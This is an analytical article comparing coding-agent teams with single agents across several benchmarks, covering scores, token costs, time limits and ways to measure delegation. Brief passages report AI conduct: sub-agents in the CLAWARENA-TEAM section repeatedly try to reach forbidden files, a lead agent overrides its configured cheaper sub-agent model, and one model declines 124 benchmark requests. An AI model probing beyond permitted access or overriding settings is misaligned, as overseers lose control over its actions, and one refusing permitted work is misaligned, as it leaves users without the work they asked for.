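Claude Code has both the largest loss and one of the largest gains from using sub-agents. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 24 fewer bug-fixing tasks with them. On LoopsBench, its task pass rate tripled, from two of 28 tasks to six. Those are very few tasks, but the six include both of the tasks it solved without sub-agents.

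With sub-agents, Codex went from solving 146 of the 354 tasks to 154, Claude Code from 164 to 122, and Kimi Code from 155 to 136. The two declines are statistically significant, but the gain isn't. These totals depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Claude Code lost 24 tasks each on SWE-bench Verified and RepoZero, but gained two on NL2Repo and four on LoopsBench. A sample with fewer bug fixes and more large projects would have made sub-agents look better.

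Test pass rates show a similar pattern. All three products gained 2.9 to 6.0 points on LoopsBench. Li and colleagues averaged the change across the products and ordered the four benchmarks with longer tasks by the size of the original code. The average rises from −8.3 points on RepoZero to 0.0 on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench.

Much of this apparent trend comes from individual products. The RepoZero figure is low mainly because Claude Code's test pass rate there fell from 64.9% to 41.5%, while the other two products' rates barely changed. On ProgramBench, the whole average gain comes from Codex, because Claude Code and Kimi Code scored under 2% both with and without sub-agents. It is plausible that larger tasks benefit more from sub-agents, but four benchmarks that also differ in many other ways are weak evidence for this.

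The effect on token use is clearer. Across all tasks, Claude Code used 1.41 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without, Kimi Code about 2.4 times and Codex 3.31 times. Even Codex, the only product that solved more tasks with sub-agents, used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with them, up from 7.7 million without.

Working in parallel didn't generally save time either. The next table gives the average length of a run in minutes, again without sub-agents first.

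| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.5 → 5.1 | 17.5 → 27.8 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| RepoZero | 6.3 → 7.2 | 29.0 → 39.3 | 17.1 → 19.3 |
| NL2Repo | 9.4 → 9.9 | 34.3 → 39.0 | 18.4 → 24.4 |
| ProgramBench | 23.4 → 24.9 | 38.7 → 38.9 | 40.1 → 39.9 |
| LoopsBench | 17.7 → 18.8 | 74.8 → 91.5 | 52.7 → 55.8 |

Runs took longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception is Kimi Code on ProgramBench, where both arms hit the 40-minute limit, so it isn't evidence of a speed-up. A failed run can be short or long for reasons unrelated to delegation, so Li and colleagues also looked at the 366 cases in which a product solved the same task in both arms. Runs with sub-agents were shorter in 102 of these cases, and at least 20% shorter in 46, about one in eight of the 366.

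Planning, briefing sub-agents, waiting for them and integrating their work all add time to a run. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, teams whose lead agent had to wait took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent, and teams whose lead agent could keep working took 1.4 to 3.1 times as long. Some teams save time, however. When Lyu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with a team, the average run on NL2Repo fell from 26.6 to 19.3 minutes, though on ProgramBench it stayed at about 40 minutes.

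The drop on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Those tasks had little to divide, yet Claude Code's runs became 59% longer and used twice as many tokens. Li and colleagues read the transcripts from all the benchmarks and found that Claude Code often put so much work into some parallel activities that it had too little time or budget left for the essential part. This may also have happened on the SWE-bench Verified bug fixes.

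### Fifty web applications at two effort levels

Vals AI tested whether extra spending on a task is better used on a team of agents or on more reasoning effort for a single agent. Li and colleagues could not compare these options because they had set every product to its highest reasoning effort. Vals AI ran GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 applications from Vibe Code Bench, as single agents and as teams, at medium and at maximum effort. In a team, the lead agent could have up to five sub-agents at once, and these could not start their own. Each of the eight setups attempted each application once. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed, the cost is an average per application, and the time is a median.

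| Model and effort | Score, single | Score, team | Cost, single | Cost, team | Minutes, single | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

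Only one of the four teams, GPT-6 Sol's at medium effort, scored significantly higher than its single agent, with a gain of 7.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4). The other three differences ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points. Opus also had little room to improve.

All four teams cost more than their single agents, 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Most of the extra money went on input that the models had already processed, because the harness resends each sub-agent's conversation, including the specification, with every model call. Providers charge less for this cached text, but the volumes are large. At maximum effort, Opus's sub-agents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

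The two models also organised their teams differently. GPT-6 Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel sub-agents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. At maximum effort, this cut the median time by more than a quarter. Opus's lead agent usually began by writing a shared specification for how the parts would fit together, then ran builder and tester sub-agents in successive waves. Working in waves leaves less to run in parallel, and at maximum effort Opus's team took 2.3 times as long as its single agent. Both lead agents had the same instruction, so an evaluator can't assume that two models will organise a team in the same way.

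### Adding a team or raising the effort

With GPT-6 Sol, switching from a single agent at medium effort to a team added 7.3 points for an extra $1.85 per application, or about 25 cents a point. Raising the single agent's effort to maximum instead added 11.4 points for an extra $3.60, or about 32 cents a point. The difference in cost per point is too small to mean much, since the interval around the team's gain is consistent with anything from 15 to 80 cents a point.

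The clearer trade-off is between score and waiting time. The medium-effort team finished in 12 minutes, while the maximum-effort single agent took 38, cost 1.6 times as much and scored 4.1 points higher. Someone waiting for the result might well choose the team, but the single agent might be preferable for a job left to run overnight.

Combining a team with higher effort brought little extra gain. If the two gains had added up, GPT-6 Sol's maximum-effort team would have reached 96.3%, but it reached 90.4%, only 1.4 points above its single agent. Perhaps a team and higher effort fix many of the same mistakes, or perhaps the applications that still fail are hard for any setup.

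For Opus, neither option had a significant effect. At maximum effort, the single agent cost almost six times as much and scored 1.7 points lower. The cheapest Opus setup in the table was therefore a reasonable choice, and a comparison only at maximum effort would have left it out. Vals AI tested just the two effort levels, so a single agent at a level between them might be better value than any setup in the table. A team should have to beat the best single agent a buyer could get, run at the effort level where that agent works best.

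### How much the time limit decides

Two of these experiments ran Claude Code on ProgramBench and got results that hardly seem compatible. In Li and colleagues' runs, it passed 1.8% of the tests without sub-agents and 0.5% with them. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, it passed 90.7% without them and 95.5% with them. The obvious possible explanations are that Lyu and colleagues used a newer model and a time limit six times as long.

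Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model Li and colleagues used, lets us check the first suspected cause. It reports the model's ProgramBench results under a budget of tokens instead of minutes.

| | Li and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Tasks | 50 | 10 | 166 |
| Limit per run | 40 minutes | 4 hours | Up to 1 million tokens of context |
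| Test pass rate, single agent | 1.8% | 90.7% | 83% |
| Test pass rate, sub-agents enabled | 0.5% | 95.5% | – |

Opus 5 passed 83% of the tests after one long session. When Anthropic let it continue from the same code in four more sessions, each starting with an empty conversation, it passed 93%. The use of an older model therefore does not explain why Claude Code stayed below 2%.

The choice of tasks can't account for the gap either. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden tests, and it counted only tests that the original passes. Even if Opus 5 had scored zero on all 34, its average over all 200 tasks would still have been about 69%. The Claude Code harness isn't an obvious cause, since Opus 5.5 did well in it.

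That leaves the 40-minute limit, combined with the slow pace of a model at its highest effort. Li and colleagues' single-agent runs in Claude Code lasted 38.7 minutes on average. If none went over 40 minutes, at most 13% ended before 30. The agent made 68 shell calls in that time, about one every 34 seconds, while Codex made one every 8 seconds and finished in 23 minutes. ProgramBench gives no credit until the program builds and runs, so an agent that runs out of time halfway may score zero.

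Vals AI's run times suggest the same thing, though they are for web applications and Opus 5.5. The median single-agent run took 20 minutes at medium effort and 75 minutes at maximum effort. A 40-minute limit would have let most of the medium-effort runs finish but stopped more than half of the maximum-effort ones. An evaluator might then have concluded that the model performs worse at higher effort.

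The near-zero scores very probably come from runs that ran out of time, so they are almost no evidence of how well Opus 5 can rebuild programs. They also don't show whether sub-agents help it, since 0.5% and 1.8% are both scores for mostly unfinished work. The 90.7% and 95.5% don't settle that question either, because they come from a different model on ten tasks, with one run per arm on each task. The 8-point gap between 83% and 90.7% also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is better than Opus 5 by that much. The direct test would be to repeat Li and colleagues' 50 tasks with the same model, effort and prompts, and a time limit of four hours or the six that Yang and colleagues allowed.

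The deadline hurt the seqtk team, but in other runs a short time limit makes a team look better. Lyu and colleagues ran six pairs with Opus 5.5 on delta and on solar, a compiler for the Solidity language, giving the team two hours and the single agent four. After two hours, the team led in all six pairs. After four hours, the single agent had roughly caught up, with 66.5% against the team's 70.5% on delta and 71.4% against 69.6% on solar.

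Scores from saved copies of the workspace show how the comparison depends on the time limit. With GPT-6 Sol on 30 ProgramBench tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that the single agent led after 20 minutes, 66.9% to 64.0%, but the team led at the end, 71.0% to 69.5%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. Anthropic's curves for a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 show a larger effect. A team of five agents with equal roles, each of which saw the full task, reached a 60% test pass rate in less than half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent with sub-agents was slower than that team for most of the run but finished with the highest score.

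The times in Anthropic's curves are calculated, not clocked, because the clock also measures how busy the servers are. For each agent i, the calculation divides the input and output tokens by fixed processing speeds and adds the time its tools took. The slowest agent sets the time for the team:

T = maxᵢ (inputᵢ / r_in + outputᵢ / r_out + toolsᵢ)

This makes the times of a single agent and a team comparable even if they ran on different days. But it can understate a team's time if waiting for another agent doesn't count as tool time. If a lead agent works for 10 minutes, waits 20 for a sub-agent and works for another 10, it has taken 40 minutes, but the formula gives 20 when the wait is left out.

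A score taken from a saved copy after 40 minutes also isn't quite the score of a 40-minute run. An agent that knows it has 40 minutes may build something small that works and then extend it, while an agent with four hours may spend the first 40 minutes investigating. In their longest experiments, Lyu and colleagues told the agents in both arms how much time remained and instructed them to keep the program buildable. Evaluators should tell the agents in both arms what the limit is and publish the share of runs in each arm that reached it.

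## Comparing at equal cost and finding where a gain comes from

A team can outscore a single agent just by using more tokens in the same time. The final scores don't show whether the single agent would have done as well on the same budget.

A team's advantage over a single agent may come from higher spending on tokens. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, in which token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. That is a correlation, and the system does research instead of writing code. Even so, a comparison of teams with single agents should report what each cost.

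### Equal time, equal cost and critical steps

Lyu and colleagues scored the saved copies of each workspace and also priced every request that the lead agent and its sub-agents made. Each run therefore has a curve of score against time and another of score against money spent.

A comparison at equal time reads both runs at the same minute t:

s_team(t) − s_single(t)

A comparison at equal cost reads each run at the moment when its total spending reaches the same amount b, whenever that happens:

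s_team(t_team(b)) − s_single(t_single(b))

Comparing at equal time and comparing at equal cost can favor different setups. When Lyu and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol on solar, the Solidity compiler, the team scored 85.4% after four hours and the single agent 73.0%. By then the team had spent $181. The single agent took 20 hours to spend that much, and at that equal cost it was 6.7 points ahead. The team is the better choice for someone who needs the compiler within four hours, but someone who can wait 20 hours would get a better result from the single agent for the same money.

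The equal-cost curve depends on a few accounting choices. Lyu and colleagues used list prices, which for GPT-5.6 Sol are $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. They applied the same prices to the two later Sol models, so cost differences between generations reflect token use, not price changes. When an agent stops, its curve stays flat at its final score, so an equal-cost comparison beyond that point compares the team with an agent that has left part of its budget unspent.

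Evaluators who count steps need a rule for those that sub-agents take at the same moment. The Kimi Team count critical steps, which they define in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾ )

The formula divides a run into stages. In each stage t, the lead agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents. S_main is the number of steps the lead agent takes in that stage, usually one, and S_sub,i is the number that sub-agent i takes. Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts, because the lead agent has to wait for it.

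Suppose a lead agent spends 12 steps exploring a task, one step starting three sub-agents and 8 steps integrating their work. The sub-agents take 10, 14 and 30 steps. The run has 12 + 1 + 30 + 8 = 51 critical steps, although the agents take 75 steps in total. Dividing the sub-agents' 54 steps evenly would give each of them 18 and reduce the run to 39 critical steps. Giving half of the 10-step job to a fourth sub-agent would leave the number of critical steps at 51, because the lead agent would still have to wait for the sub-agent that takes 30.

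The Kimi Team limited critical steps in both training and evaluation, so starting extra sub-agents helps only if it shortens the longest branch. However, critical steps don't measure monetary cost, since the agents in the example take 75 steps in total however the lead agent divides the work. A step with ten minutes of reasoning also counts the same as a step that lists a folder. Finally, the measure is suited to lead agents that wait for the whole group, as in Kimi Code. A Codex lead agent keeps working in the meantime, so adding its steps to those of the slowest sub-agent would count overlapping work twice.

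Cost comparisons also need a rule for failed runs. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on 166 office and research tasks, and counts critical steps and cost only on tasks that the agents completed, on the grounds that savings matter only there. This can make a wasteful team look cheap. If a team solves six tasks at $5 each and fails four at $20 each, its average cost on solved tasks is $5, but the user has paid $110 for six solutions, or about $18 each.

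### Results on randomly drawn tasks

Lyu and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 30 random tasks from each of NL2Repo and ProgramBench, with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tasks in each set. Every agent worked until it declared the task finished or reached the four-hour limit. The lead agents delegated in every GPT-5.6 Sol team run. The table gives average test pass rates and average costs per task for teams whose sub-agents were copies of the lead agent.

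| Benchmark and model | Single, score | Team, score | Single, cost | Team, cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 | 2.6 |

The team outscored the single agent in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. This consistency is the best evidence that the gain is real, because the individual gains are uncertain. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3.3 to +8.4 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.5 of the 4.7 points come from a single program, hush, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. The median gain across tasks with that model was 1.5 points.

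On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.2% as a single agent at an average of $5.69 per task, and 77.4% as a team at $18.32. The team's extra 1.2 points therefore cost $12.63 per task, or more than $10 a point, while Vals AI's cheapest team gained a point for about 25 cents. The cost curve also shows that the single agent stays ahead at every budget up to about $23, roughly four times its average spending per task. At $3, the single agent scores 67.6% and the team scores 0%.

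The zero may understate the team's progress, because ProgramBench gives no credit for modules that the lead agent has not yet connected. NL2Repo does give such credit, and on it the team scores 31.5% at $3, compared with 67.1% for the single agent. A lead agent told it had only $3 might also have started fewer sub-agents.

The comparison at $18.32 is unfair in the opposite direction, because the single agent stopped after spending less than a third of that. A buyer could run the single agent three times for $17.07, but would need a way to pick the best attempt without seeing the hidden tests. The buyer could also have one agent work longer or check its work more, which Lyu and colleagues tested in later experiments.

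### How far token use explains a gain

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that gave single agents and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, which models use to reason before answering. The experiment tested older models (Qwen3, a distilled DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5) on questions that require combining several facts.

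In the team design closest to a lead agent with sub-agents, a planner divides the question, workers solve the parts in parallel with equal shares of the token budget, and another call combines their answers. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, this team averaged 36.9% across models and datasets, compared with 41.8% for the single agent. At 10,000 tokens, the team averaged 39.9% and the single agent 42.6%. The best teams of other designs came within half a point of the single agent at 10,000 tokens. Teams had a clear advantage only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

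The caps limited token use but did not equalise it. With a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about twice as many in a team that worked step by step. The single agent therefore kept up with the team while using fewer thinking tokens.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team passes on from that context. Because M comes only from C, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

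I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text behind it. An agent that uses its whole context well should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context well and that messages between agents add nothing to what is already in that context. Coding agents may break both assumptions. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team working step by step beat the single agent. In a coding task, sub-agents also run programs and read files that the lead agent has never looked at, so their reports can contain information that isn't in its context. The experiment is a good reason to control budgets, but we can't use it to predict whether a single agent or a team will do better at coding.

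In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, teams made 44 to 140 tool calls per ProgramBench task, compared with about 19 to 22 for single agents, and cost three to seven times as much. It matters what the extra calls were for, because a single agent might be able to do the same work for less.

### Checks that the single agent skipped

On atlas, a tool for managing database schemas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. The sub-agents wrote none of the team's final code, which was normal for that model. In one round of runs on the 30 random ProgramBench tasks, the lead agents started 331 sub-agents, and only two wrote part of a program. Nearly all the others ran the reference program and reported how it behaved.

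Lyu and colleagues therefore suspected that the single agent had too few checks. They read the final steps of 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks and found that every agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed. Some of those checks were very narrow. On skeema, a database tool, no agent had tested its program against a working database server.

To test the idea, they added a "probe sentence" to the single agent's prompt. It tells the agent to try the reference program's commands, options and input formats before writing any code, record the results, and check its own program against all of them before finishing. On atlas, this raised the single agent's score to 75%, close to the team's 77%. The average single-agent run cost $3.80 with the sentence and $2.20 without it, while the average team run cost $31.

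They repeated the experiment on 16 of ProgramBench's 18 hard tasks with three generations of the model. Gains are in points over the plain single agent.

| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from a team | Gain from the probe sentence | Single agent's run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | 32 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | 19 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | 67 min |

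With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the team's average gain and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for the team. The sentence's gain came almost entirely from five of the 15 tasks with a score, which improved by 12 to 28 points each. The other ten averaged about zero, so the median gain was 1.3 points. The sentence seems to help a lot when an agent has missed a large part of the program's behaviour and very little otherwise.

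The number of checks doesn't track the scores well. Lyu and colleagues counted the commands that ran the agent's program and the reference program on the same input. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the median task had about 15 such commands with a single agent, 17 with a team and 24 with a single agent given the probe sentence. The agent with the sentence ran the most checks but didn't outscore the team. One reason for the mismatch is that the count leaves out exploration done before the agent has a program to compare. The prompt experiment is better evidence, although the sentence also made the runs 55% longer, so it changed more than checking.

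The sentence doesn't always help. In another harness, DeepSeek's dsh, it didn't improve GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on four hard tasks. NL2Repo has no reference program, so Lyu and colleagues instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and its scores fell on all four tasks they tried.

Better feedback closed the gap between single agents and teams on one NL2Repo library, sqlparse. In four-hour runs without visible tests, single agents averaged 71.5% and teams 82.0%. When Lyu and colleagues put 93 of the 461 tests in the workspace and graded the agents on the rest, the single agent reached 86.7% and two teams reached 86.1% and 87.0%. This is one task with few runs, but it fits the idea that the teams' advantage had come from finding out what was wrong with their code.

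Separate experiments support the same interpretation for ProgramBench. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* tested teams whose lead agents were told to delegate only exploration and planning, and to write and verify the code themselves. These teams scored as well as teams that delegated every stage, at half the cost. On a small set of Commit0 tasks, where the agent receives the tests and a skeleton of the code, delegating the implementation helped most. Extra exploration is probably less useful when the task already provides the information that exploration would find.

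### Whether newer models gain less from a team

The average gain from using a team on the hard tasks fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points over the three model generations. Lyu and colleagues link this to better checking by the single agent. GPT-6.1 Sol works for 67 minutes before it stops, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. On atlas, it reaches 88% alone, and a team adds only 2 points.

One program, quinn, accounts for much of the fall. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a sub-agent added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds, and the team finished 28.4 points behind the single agent. Without quinn, the average gains would be about 8.1, 7.1 and 4.9 points.

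The trend also reverses on the ten of the 16 tasks that came from the random sample, where the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. The decline comes mainly from the other six tasks, which include Atlas. Their average gain fell from 15 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to about 3 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models seem to need less help on programs where the older agent stopped far too early. But with GPT-6.1 Sol, teams still gained 8 to 10 points on six of the hard tasks, including a typesetting program and a CSS minifier, so it is too early to say that better models make teams unnecessary.

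### Runs of up to 20 hours

When an agent stops early, its result doesn't show what it would do with a team's budget, so Lyu and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they didn't let agents stop. Whenever an agent declared the task finished, it got a message with the time left and a request to keep comparing its program with the reference. Single agents had up to 20 hours. Teams spend money much faster, so they had four hours, except for one team on delta, the diff viewer, which ran for 8.5 hours. The teams were also told to use sub-agents aggressively and give each one its own module.

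Team runs of this kind with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average, so the experiment covers only three hard tasks. The score and cost columns are for GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of its runs. The last two columns give the team's lead in points when both setups had spent the same amount.

| Task | Single agent | Team | Team's lead at equal cost, GPT-5.6 Sol | Team's lead at equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
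| delta | 75.2% for $260 | 91.5% for $1,201 | +8.7 | +10.3 |
| lightningcss | 77.1% for $435 | 77.7% for $269 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| solar | 66.4% for $128 | 46.0% for $73 | −10.7 | −6.7 |

On delta, the team's final score is 16 points higher than the single agent's, but only about half of that gap remains at equal cost. That is still the clearest advantage for a team in any of these experiments. The single agent led until both had spent about $100, and the team was ahead from about $150, so a comparison that stopped at $50 would have favoured the single agent.

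On lightningcss, the CSS minifier, the difference is too small to count as a lead. On solar, the GPT-5.6 Sol team did badly partly because its lead agent broke working code and then stopped editing after 2.3 hours. Two more attempts reached 54% and 57%, still below the single agent's score.

These results show that a team can overtake a single agent at equal cost, but not how often that happens. Lyu and colleagues chose delta because, when the long runs began, it had the largest gain from a team and the lowest single-agent score, so the effect there is probably larger than usual. They picked the other two tasks from hard ones on which single agents had scored between 45% and 65%. Each equal-cost lead on delta comes from one run per setup.

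### Starting again with an empty conversation

Over many hours, a single agent can get stuck on a narrow part of the task. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent on delta passed 706 of 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20. Its output had already matched the reference program's on all 34 examples supplied with the task, so it began generating its own random inputs. In the last six hours, it spent 79% of its edit-and-test cycles fixing failures on those inputs, while whole features of the program remained unfinished.

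Every sub-agent starts with an empty conversation, which might help a team avoid this. Lyu and colleagues tested the idea without sub-agents. They took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in two ways. One agent kept its old conversation, which the product shortens automatically when it gets too long. The other worked in a series of three-hour sessions, each starting with an empty conversation and the code so far.

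The chain was ahead after the first hour in all six cases (three tasks with two models each), but it finished clearly ahead in only one, delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. In that case, the agent with the old conversation gained no tests in the first hour. It spent 52 of its 55 comparisons on syntax highlighting, which accounted for one of its 173 failing tests. Two new sessions that started from the same code reread the manual, tried many other features, and gained 19 and 48 tests in that hour.

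In this case, a single agent with an occasional fresh start did about as well as a team for the same money, which comes close to explaining the team's whole advantage. When each setup had spent $153, including the cost of the hours before the restart, the two chains with fresh starts scored 91.7% and 89.3%, a team that had worked from the beginning scored 90.1%, and the agent that kept its conversation scored 82.5%.

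That explanation does not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task. New sessions led by less than a point after the first hour, and at equal cost every single-agent run, restarted or not, ended 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team. Restarting a single agent is cheap and its effect varies so much by model that evaluators testing whether sub-agents are worth paying for should include it as a third condition.

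### One large file or many small ones

The remaining possible source of delta is the structure of the code. The GPT-5.6 Sol single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file. The team wrote 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. Smaller modules might make it easier to change one feature without damaging another. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent again kept most of the code in one file, and the team again finished well ahead.

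Lyu and colleagues observed this difference but didn't test its effect on the score, and several of their results are evidence against a simple link between modularity and score. On lightningcss, the GPT-5.6 Sol single agent also wrote one large file, yet it matched the team's score. Across 20 tasks in ordinary runs, the correlation between the team's extra files and its score gain was only 0.10. In those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a median of one file with or without sub-agents, so modularity can't explain most of its gains there.

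Dividing code can also create gaps between the parts. On lua, a programming-language interpreter, a team gave each of the nine standard libraries to a different sub-agent. Two of the libraries needed information from inside the interpreter, which the lead agent had written, but no agent built the connection. That missing connection accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

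A direct test would tell a single agent to divide its program into modules and leave everything else unchanged. The closest to this is the control run on delta, in which a single agent received the team's instructions. Its score at four hours rose from 54.1% to 57.6%, compared with 67.9% for teams. But those instructions also asked for each module to have its own tests, so even this small gain may not come from code structure.

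### Copies or cheaper sub-agents

If sub-agents mostly explore, a cheaper model might do the job as well as a copy. Lyu and colleagues tested this on the 60 random tasks by giving a GPT-5.6 Sol lead agent sub-agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost about one-twentieth as much. These mixed teams did worse than a single agent on both benchmarks. On NL2Repo they scored 65.3%, compared with 67.7% for the single agent and 70.6% for a team of copies. On ProgramBench the corresponding scores were 74.0%, 76.2% and 77.4%.

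Using cheap sub-agents didn't make the runs cheap either. On NL2Repo, the sub-agents accounted for only 3% of the team's total cost, but the lead agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent, presumably because it had to brief them and deal with what they returned. The Luna sub-agents ran at medium reasoning effort and the Sol copies at a much higher setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

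The job may matter as much as the model. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* reports the same pairing, Sol with Luna, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, with lead agents that had instructions to use their sub-agents for one stage of the work. The paper measures efficiency as the gain per extra dollar:

η = (R_team − R_single) / (C_team − C_single)

where R is the average score and C the total cost. When the lead agent had to wait for its sub-agents, Luna sub-agents that only explored and planned gained 51 points per extra $100 across the benchmark, compared with 3.8 for Sol sub-agents doing the same job. Luna sub-agents that wrote code cost more than a single agent working alone and lowered the score, giving an η of −12. Those that only tested the finished program left the score about the same.

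The cheap explorers may have helped because the lead agent can check or ignore a report about the reference program, whereas it has to repair or replace bad code. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the same two models may have done poorly together because the lead agent decided for itself what to delegate.

A high η doesn't show that a team beats a single agent at equal cost, because the formula compares the team with a single agent that spent less. Figures per $100 can also exaggerate small gains. The Luna explorers recovered 47.5% of the gain from a full team of copies for 13.9% of the added cost, so they gained more per added dollar but missed more than half of the total gain. With 16 Luna explorers, the team came within 1.4 points of the team of copies at 70% lower cost, though this result comes from a single run.

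Setting a cheaper default model for sub-agents doesn't guarantee cheaper sub-agents, because the lead agent may be able to override the default. Lyu and colleagues set Claude Code to use Haiku 4.5 by default for the sub-agents of an Opus 5.5 lead agent. The average score on nine ProgramBench tasks was 95.6%, almost the same as the 95.5% when the sub-agents were copies of the lead agent. But on the delta task, where the team with Haiku as its default scored 84.3%, the lead agent had chosen Opus for 17 of its 32 sub-agents.

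## Testing the lead model with a fixed set of workers

Replacing copies with cheaper sub-agents shows how much the sub-agents matter. Evaluators can also keep the sub-agents (often called workers) the same and change only the lead model. If one team then outscores another, the difference can't come from better sub-agents.

The lead agent also has to delegate, or there is nothing to compare. *DecisionBench* (2026) lets models call on a fixed pool of other models, and reports almost no delegation on τ-bench, one of its task suites. Many tests with fixed sub-agents therefore deny the lead agent something the task requires. They remove its tools, as AOrchestra does, withhold some of the files, or use material in a format it can't read.

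### A lead agent that reads only text

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents 41 scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science. Each scenario is a workspace of documents, data, images, recordings and videos, with a series of tasks called rounds. Before 44 of the 258 rounds, new or corrected files arrive that change the right answers.

The lead agent reads only text and can open only part of the workspace. To work with anything else, it must create sub-agents and choose each one's instructions, model, tools and permitted files. The sub-agents always run on Google's Gemma 4 models, a 31-billion-parameter one for text, images and video and a smaller one for audio. In one smart-home scenario, a written transcript gives a wrong humidity reading, and the lead agent gets the answer wrong if it relies on the transcript instead of having a sub-agent examine the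 original. A script, rather than a language model, checks the result of every round.

The score multiplies the share of rounds completed, C, by the mean of four measures of how the lead agent manages its sub-agents:

Score = C × (T + R + F + M) / 4

| Measure | How it works for each sub-agent | Claude Fable 5 | Eleven strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, tool precision | Share of the tools it received that it used | 76.4% | 67–80% |
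| R, read-only compliance | 0 if it had a read-only job but received a tool that can change files, otherwise 1 | 98.8% | 92–99% |
| F, file-access precision | Files it opened, divided by files it was allowed to open | 49.2% | 37–49% |
| M, choice of model | 1 if a vision sub-agent opened an image or video, or an audio sub-agent opened a recording; always 1 for a text sub-agent | 97.9% | 93–98% |

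Claude Fable 5 completed 192 of the 258 rounds (74.4%) and averaged 80.6% on its four management measures. Its score is the product of these two figures, 60.0%, the highest of the twelve models. Fable 5 declined 124 requests, mostly in one security scenario, and the harness passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, so the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

No model exceeded 50% on file-access precision, so sub-agents typically had access to about twice as many files as they opened, or more. Xiong and colleagues see this as a safety problem, because a sub-agent that misbehaves can do more damage with more access. But some of the excess may be unavoidable. A lead agent that can't open a folder may not know which files in it are relevant, and a sub-agent that searches the folder needs access to files it will never open.

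A lead agent can also raise its precision by giving its sub-agents too little access. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the third-best file-access precision, 46.3%, but its sub-agents each tried an average of 5.8 times to reach something forbidden. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same precision, 47.5%, with only 0.5 attempts per sub-agent. An evaluator needs both the precision and the number of forbidden attempts to tell whether a lead agent granted only the access its sub-agents needed or too little.

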